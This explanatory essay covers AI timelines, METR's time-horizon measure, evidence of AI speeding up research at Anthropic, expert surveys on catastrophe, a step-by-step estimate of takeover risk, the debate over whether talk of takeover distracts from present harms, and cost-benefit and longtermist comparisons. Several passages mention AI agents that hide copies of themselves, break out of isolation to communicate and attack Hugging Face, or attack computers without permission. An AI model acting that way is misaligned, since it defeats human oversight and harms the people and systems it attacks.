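In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Perhaps they expected a long delay between the two, but the questions sound nearly the same, so it seems more likely that the wording changed their answers.

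The AI Futures Project's forecasters give much earlier dates. In November 2026 they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher", which could do every part of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 |
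| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI can do every part of AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

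Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22% said AGI is already here. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Yet 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it shows that a date for AGI means little without a definition.

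### How long a task can AI complete?

Some of these forecasts rely on METR's *time horizon*. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

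METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for models released since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated progress on this measure. In the spring of 2026 they predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts evidently expected a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, getting from three hours to eight would take only about ten months.

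However, METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because it has too few long ones to test the best models. The tasks also have clear answers, so completing a two-day programming job doesn't show that a model could deceive a company for two days, let alone hold power while people try to take it back.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 assume something like I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Until recently, the evidence that AI was speeding up this research came mainly from AI companies and was hard to interpret.

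Anthropic, for example, said that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this made them more than twice as productive, provided each line was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI may well write longer code than people do. Anthropic had also surveyed its employees about the effects of its models, but METR (2026) thought the results were little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

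In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the company privately estimated the speedup at just under twofold.

METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, using benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees, and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research.

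Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models' rate of progress has increased by far less. The employees may have been exaggerating, but research could also speed up less than individual work does, because some steps, such as training a model, don't get shorter when people write code faster.

METR's estimate warrants caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Also, much of the acceleration appears in models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

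METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement.

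OpenAI published its own data later in November and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system.

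So there is decent evidence that progress at one company has roughly doubled in pace, but no good evidence yet that this is true of the whole industry or that it will last. Even a lasting doubling would not be an explosion, since ten years' worth of work would still take five. If the pace instead doubled again every year, the same work would take two and a half years. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

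The AI Futures Project called METR's report the biggest influence on its new dates. Earlier in 2026, it had judged AI to be advancing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It now says the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of that scenario, if METR is right. Many others also moved their forecasts earlier after reading the report, so their agreement should not count as several independent pieces of evidence.

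### How likely is a catastrophe?

Few large surveys ask directly about takeover. A common substitute is to ask about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That definition would include a pandemic that terrorists made with AI's help, but exclude a takeover in which nobody died.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on subjects relevant to existential risk. Although participants could discuss their reasons, the experts' median probability for such a catastrophe by 2100 remained about six times the superforecasters'.

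In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent April and May discussing why they disagreed, but Koçak and colleagues report that they converged very little. The disagreement seems to have been mostly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow, and they couldn't get evidence about the 2040s from two months of discussion.

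The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* repeats the question for 2026, but under different assumptions. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
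| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts were much more worried about smaller disasters. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some thought such events would lead governments to prevent anything worse.

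AI Impacts asks researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to takeover. In 2023 it randomly assigned researchers one of three versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Researchers who share his view may have been less likely to answer, which would push the median up.

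In a survey from December 2024, researchers' median estimate of the risk was 10%, but a quarter put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. Low estimates are also hard to interpret, because some researchers may give them only because they expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous, in which case the estimates aren't evidence against restricting it.

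Researchers sound less worried when asked a different question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Existential risk was not the main answer when researchers were asked what worried them most about AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about a harm that seems certain.

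Public figures' estimates are often higher, and people repeat estimates carelessly. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The newspaper's summary changed this to "this decade", but ten years from September 2026 runs to 2036. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described AI Impacts' median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered disempowerment.

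Most surveyed forecasters seem to expect nothing on the scale of a takeover before 2030. Mother Jones reports that even among people who work on these risks, the usual view is that the most extreme dangers are years rather than months away. But some well-informed people think takeover could happen within a year or two, so it is no longer accurate to call it simply a long-term scenario.

### What goes into a number like 0.2%?

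One way to estimate the chance of takeover is to break it into steps. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that by 2030 some AI system will be capable enough to take over. If one is, there is a 10% chance that it makes a serious attempt, and if it does, a 10% chance that it succeeds.

Chance of takeover = chance of capability × chance of an attempt × chance of success

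20% × 10% × 10% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

Changing any one number changes the result in proportion:

| Assumptions | Capability | Attempt | Success | Takeover by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| AI improves faster | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Training produces worse aims | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| People have better defences | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Pessimistic about everything | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
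| Optimistic about everything | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.0005% |

The last two results differ by a factor of 30,000, although sensible people could defend most of the guesses behind them. Joe Carlsmith's argument for takeover has a similar structure, with six premises. He multiplied his own estimates for them and ended up above 10%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* points out that reviewers who used the same model got different answers.

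The multiplication is easy to misuse, because each percentage must be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened. For example, someone who thinks today's AI systems would probably fail to take over should not use that as the chance of success, because the last step concerns a system already capable enough that it might succeed.

The 10% chance of success also has to cover all attempts combined. If ten systems tried independently and each had a 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time, which would raise the overall result from 0.2% to 1.3%. The attempts would not be independent, though, since a failed one would make people more careful. The calculation also leaves out a gradual handover of control, in which no system makes an attempt.

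The percentages in the table are judgements, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

Evidence can still make some judgements better than others. For example, if investigators found that an AI agent had spent months hiding copies of itself, everyone should raise their estimate of how likely a serious takeover attempt is.

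## Does talk of takeover draw attention and money away from present harms?

If investigators did find an AI agent hiding copies of itself, the story would fill the news for weeks, and an audit of biased court software published that month might go unread. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that this happens generally, so that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. It combines at least three claims, which researchers can test separately:

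- *Individual concern*: people who hear about existential risk worry less about present harms.
- *Media and politics*: journalists and governments that take up existential risk neglect present harms.
- *Money and staff*: funders and employers move resources from present harms to existential risk.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing of the year on superintelligence.

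### What headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence is on whether talk of takeover makes individuals less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

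Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
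| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few results would look significant by luck. The p-values in the table are adjusted upwards to allow for this.

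Only one result in the table favours the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on the ten-point scale. The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is not enough on its own to dismiss the result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 used the same question and found a slight rise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

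In Study 3, participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people forget about bias or job losses.

But people can rate every danger a ten, while their attention is limited. Someone who still thinks biased software is serious may nevertheless spend the evening reading about superintelligence. The experiments also can't show how talk of takeover affects institutions. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas a minister might hear about takeover from advisers and company executives for years and then have to choose the subject of one bill. What the minister heard could influence that choice even if public concern stayed the same.

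Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument himself, said when the paper appeared that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the feared effects had not appeared, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate. This is one expert's impression, but it carries some weight because he was arguing against his own earlier position.

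### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The study could assign an article to more than one category.

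| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

About 1,200 of the more than 16,000 articles mentioned existential risk, so even if each had displaced one about present harms, existential risk can't have pushed present harms out of the news in general. It could still have displaced them from the front pages. The study wouldn't show this, because it counts a lead story and a short inside-page item equally. The sample also ends well before the incidents of 2026, which probably raised the share of articles about loss of control.

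The percentages are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and they used GPT-4o to classify the harms. When they checked 1,060 of its classifications, about 15% were plainly wrong.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same team, suggests that the two sides also mean different things by AI safety. In the category "safety failures and limitations", right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose guardrails users could easily break. About 20% of the American articles fell into this category, but not all of them were about takeover.

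### What governments discuss

Critics have a better case about governments. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety dominated two major efforts to govern AI: Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 group of rich democracies discussed AI. Meanwhile, researchers had documented discrimination, privacy violations, exploited workers and environmental damage. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, according to whether the harms affect individuals, society or the natural world.

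They also explain how an agenda can leave out a harm that everyone knows about. Suppose a company discovers that its recruitment software is biased against black applicants. The company may record this as a risk to its reputation, even though it was the applicants who lost jobs. If mostly companies and technical experts decide what counts as a risk, the applicants' loss may never reach the agenda. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that the communities AI harms most have little say in such decisions.

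The summit's programme gives them some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms.

However, a review of research on harms can't show that talk of extinction kept those harms off the agenda. Poor communities and minorities had little influence over technology policy long before 2023, so the summit might have neglected them anyway. To test the claim, someone would have to compare agendas before and after existential risk became prominent, which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not do.

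Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table below, and the second is that these effects distract from real harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

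| Alleged effect | Their reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and advocate self-regulation | Executives are powerful in many industries because they have money, and many other people signed the extinction statement. |
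| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands. Google switched off Gemini's image generation of people after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning with particular care. Most of it holds up. But several replies rest on a single example, and showing that executives were already powerful doesn't rule out that they sometimes use talk of extinction to change the subject.

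Swoboda and colleagues defend the British summit by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming because other environmental problems are more local. The comparison only partly works, because many influence operations and much of the trade in personal data cross borders and would have suited an international summit.

They rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp. He noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose during and after the publicity about extinction. He also estimated the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in other subjects, and found no clear effect for most of them. However,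 interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and less interest in copyright.

Grunewald rightly considers each piece of this evidence weak. ChatGPT made people more curious about everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a real distraction. For example, interest in AI ethics might have grown by 30% without the talk of extinction and by only 20% with it, and a graph would show an increase either way.

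Newer data on American policy doesn't clearly favour either side. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on an AI model's classification of 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and proposals. The documents covered security, robustness and governance more than most social, economic and environmental risks. Critics could see this as evidence that a technical idea of safety is crowding out attention to social harms.

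But security and robustness are mostly about hacked or unreliable software, which is a present problem. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers over 950 documents from the same archive. It reports that the three least covered risks included the devaluation of human work and the danger from AI systems interacting with each other, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. So the documents neglected both a risk that concerns people who fear takeover and one that concerns their critics.

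The high ranking of "governance failure" in these results means little, because MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied the category. More importantly, totals for a whole period can't show whether one topic drew attention away from another. Researchers would need to check whether documents about present harms became rarer when documents about catastrophe became more common.

### Does takeover talk serve AI companies?

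Writers in Scientific American accuse AI companies of using pseudoscientific research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that, in their view, hinted at a theoretical apocalypse and avoided real harms. The suspicion is reasonable. A company that says its product might end the world is also claiming it is extraordinarily powerful. A rule about future superintelligence also costs the company less today than a rule about biased software it already sells.

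However, companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues cite tobacco and energy firms as examples, and think exaggerating a danger would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it.

People with a financial stake in AI also disagree about takeover. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the British summit's focus on existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and treats almost any call for caution as a threat to progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) note in *The Stories We Govern By* that he dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" in his manifesto. It would be odd for these three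 to oppose talk of takeover if it were simply good for business.

Events in 2026 also count against the argument. OpenAI halted training after its September breach. California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, so if talk of losing control was meant to keep the authorities away, it failed in that case.

Companies may still be acting in their own interest when they talk about takeover. One firm may gain from sounding responsible and another from dismissing the danger, and the same firm can warn publicly about distant catastrophe while discouraging its staff from reporting specific problems. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI preferred to restrict discussion of all harms, but the allegation is also consistent with OpenAI using distant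 risks to distract from present ones.

A better test would compare what companies say about extinction with what they lobby for. If the firms that warned most about extinction also lobbied hardest against rules on privacy and discrimination, the accusation would be much stronger. Even then, a company's motives wouldn't show whether takeover is likely.

### Money and staff

If fear of extinction had taken money from work on present harms, organisations doing that work should have had more trouble raising funds after the spring of 2023. Grunewald found no sign of this. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants that year to groups including the Algorithmic Justice League. In November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. But foundations can take many months to change their priorities, so a slow shift would not have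 shown up in 2023.

The $200 million pledge is also hard to compare with spending on existential safety. The philanthropies gave no timetable, so nobody can convert the pledge into an annual figure, and a pledge isn't the same as money spent. The comparison also depends on what is counted. A total for philanthropic grants would leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is part of the effort against takeover, but adding those teams would also bring in people who mainly stop chatbots from giving offensive answers. A total for present harms could likewise include or exclude a social media company's moderators, or a law professor who spends half her time on algorithmic bias.

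Even a perfect comparison of the two totals wouldn't settle the matter, because talk of takeover might attract new money. Some invented figures show why:

Money for present harms = total money for AI risks × share for present harms

Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI risks, $80 million of it on present harms. Publicity about takeover then brings in new donors, and the share for present harms falls from 80% to 50%. Present harms get more money than before only if the total has grown to more than $160 million. If the total has doubled to $200 million, they get $100 million. If it has reached only $120 million, they get $60 million, and the critics are right. A falling share is therefore not enough to prove distraction, and neither is a large funding gap between the two fields.

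Staff are even harder to assign to one side. Britain launched what is now its AI Security Institute at the same 2023 summit that critics say ignored present harms. The institute has since measured how voters use chatbots for political information and tested whether AI models attack computers without permission. It was created largely because of fears of catastrophe, but it has produced some of the best evidence about a near-term effect. Still, researchers who spend time on loss of control have less time to study elections.

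### When the two concerns compete

The two concerns compete most directly when they draw on the same limited money, legislative time or votes. A foundation with $10 million left this year can't spend the same dollars on both an audit of welfare software and a study of deceptive AI agents. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill before an election, and adding a section on catastrophic risk could leave the bill without the votes it needs to pass.

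Remedies for takeover and for present harms can also compete. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants international control and an "off switch" for AI development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms and wants marginalised communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. A government that builds a central agency run by technical experts might serve the first institute's aim and ignore the second's. But the comparison covers only one text from each camp and doesn't examine how governments have responded.

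In other cases, the two concerns can strengthen each other. In TIME, Brauner and Chan argue for independent audits of AI laboratories, partly because audits have uncovered bias in facial recognition and could catch systems that subvert human control. People who care about either problem therefore have a reason to support the same law, which may need both groups' support to pass. Alarm about takeover can also lead politicians to think about AI for the first time, and some of them will go on to ask about deepfakes.

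Some critics conclude that work on present problems makes most spending on takeover risk unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. These critics say that AI becomes an existential danger only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. They argue that society already has good reasons to correct these failings, and that doing so would also reduce the danger of takeover.

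There is some truth in this, since basic precautions might well have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But somebody has to find out which precautions matter. In that attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. Checking whether isolated agents can communicate is research on loss of control, which an organisation that spent its whole budget on present harms would probably not have done.

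## How can a present harm be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

A foundation that wants to fund both an audit of welfare software and a study of deceptive AI agents still has to decide how much to give each. That depends on how much difference the next unit of money or effort would make, which economists call its effect *at the margin*, not just on how large the problems are. Human extinction would be far worse than any number of wrongful debts, but if another $10 million would do nothing to prevent extinction and would correct 5,000 debts, the foundation should spend it on correcting the debts.

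### Expected value at the margin

The usual method is to compare *expected values*. To get an expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives.

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 10,000 people. The second slightly lowers the chance that AI causes human extinction. If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today:

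Expected lives saved = reduction in the chance of extinction × 8 billion

Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, fewer than the 10,000 saved by the first programme, so the first programme is better. The two programmes are equal if the reduction is 1.25 in a million, and the second is better if the reduction is larger.

This calculation doesn't depend on longtermism, because it leaves out everyone who might be born later. It doesn't depend on takeover being likely either. A programme would match the first one if it cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999875%, or from 0.01% to 0.009875%.

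It is hard to tell whether such a small reduction has happened. Humanity's survival would be almost no evidence that a programme had changed the odds by one in a million. Researchers could estimate each step separately, such as how often a new monitor catches an agent copying itself and how often an uncaught agent would do serious damage, but an error in any of these estimates would carry through to the result.

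The programme could also backfire, because research that makes AI systems easier to control might lead companies to deploy them sooner. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the programme lowers the risk by 5 in a million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in a million, so the government should choose the first programme. If the chance of success is 65%, the expected reduction is 1.5 in a million and the government should choose the second. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which percentage is right.

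### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a set of programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, using the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Together, the programmes would cost the US government up to $400 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley assume they would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

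Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's chance of dying in one would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives. The Department of Transportation bases its value for a life on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, and its lowest figure is $7 million. At that value, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if the benefit comes only after ten years and the government uses a high discount rate. Americans already alive would get about 80% of the benefit.

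The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley consider cautious. On their other assumptions, the programmes would break even at about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so the result doesn't show that the AI work is worth its cost. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 15 in a million to break even.

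A programme can also pass this test without being the best use of the money. Worldwide, a reduction of 0.1 points would save 5 million expected lives at $80,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000. A donor who counts only living people should therefore prefer bednets, although these programmes may well be better value than another road-safety rule.

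Most near-term harms from AI are harder to include in the comparison because they don't kill anyone. Economists could ask people what they would pay to avoid a wrongful debt, but poor people can't offer much, even if the debt would ruin them. A fair election is also hard to price because nobody can buy one just for themselves. Pricing these harms may therefore understate them, but leaving them out certainly would.

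### Does a later catastrophe matter less?

Governments usually *discount* future costs and benefits, which means giving them less weight, partly because money invested today can grow and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies have used discount rates between 2% and 7% a year.

Weight of a future loss = 1 ÷ (1 + annual rate)^years

| Years until the loss | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at 7% a year |
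|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 51% |
| 25 | 48% | 18% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% |

If extinction would come in 25 years and the government discounts at 3%, the second programme has to lower the risk by 2.6 in a million, instead of 1.25 in a million, to match 10,000 lives saved today. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much the programme lowers the risk, which could easily be a factor of a hundred. Discounting therefore has little effect on the comparison if takeover is a few decades away or less. It matters much more over longer periods. At 3%, a loss 1,000 years from now counts for less than a trillionth of the same loss today.

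It is also unclear whether anyone should discount lives at all. Money can grow, but dying in 2050 is no less bad for the person who dies than dying today. According to Greaves and MacAskill, almost all moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later, and 38% of specialist economists in one survey agreed. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that most people's moral attitudes favour the present. This helps explain how people vote, but it doesn't show that they are right to favour the present.

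*The Paradox of Doom* presents a 2025 economic model in which a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it, presumably because people who may not survive have less reason to sacrifice for the future. If the model is right, low spending on a danger is poor evidence that the danger is small.

### Strong longtermism

*Strong longtermism* holds that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, which for Greaves and MacAskill starts about 100 years from now. They argue that the expected number of future people is enormous and that we can improve those people's lives or make sure that they exist.

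If 10 billion people live in each century for a million years, there will be 100 trillion future people. If humanity settles other planets or creates conscious computer programs, there could be far more. These larger possibilities account for most of the expected number of future people even if they are unlikely, and Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of that number is at least 10^24, or a trillion trillion.

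Thornley's *Summary* of the paper uses the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, we can compare this with spending the same sum on bednets:

| People counted | Expected lives saved by alignment work | Lives saved by bednets |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion alive today | 80,000 | 250,000 |
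| 100 trillion future people | 1 billion | 250,000 |
| 10^24 future people | 10^19 | 250,000 |

Here the choice depends on whether future people count. If $1 billion instead bought a 1-in-10,000 chance, alignment work would save an expected 800,000 lives, more than bednets would, even counting only people alive today.

Counting future people doesn't always reverse the answer either. In another of Thornley's examples, spending $250 billion on health systems lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2.2 million. If there will be 10^24 future people, this saves around 200 million expected lives per $100. If there will be 100 trillion, it saves about 0.018, fewer than the 0.025 that $100 of bednets would save. The longtermist case for this spending therefore depends heavily on possibilities such as space settlement.

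Some people think a person who is never born loses nothing, so extinction is terrible only for those who die in it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that superintelligent AI could also leave a large population living badly for a very long time. Preventing that would benefit people who will exist anyway.

Strong longtermism could demand a great deal from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley give the examples of building isolated underground colonies and cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for small reductions in existential risk. They think that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, and that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

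Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Even if the next $1 billion should go to reducing existential risk, further money might be better spent elsewhere after governments had put hundreds of billions into it.

### Four objections

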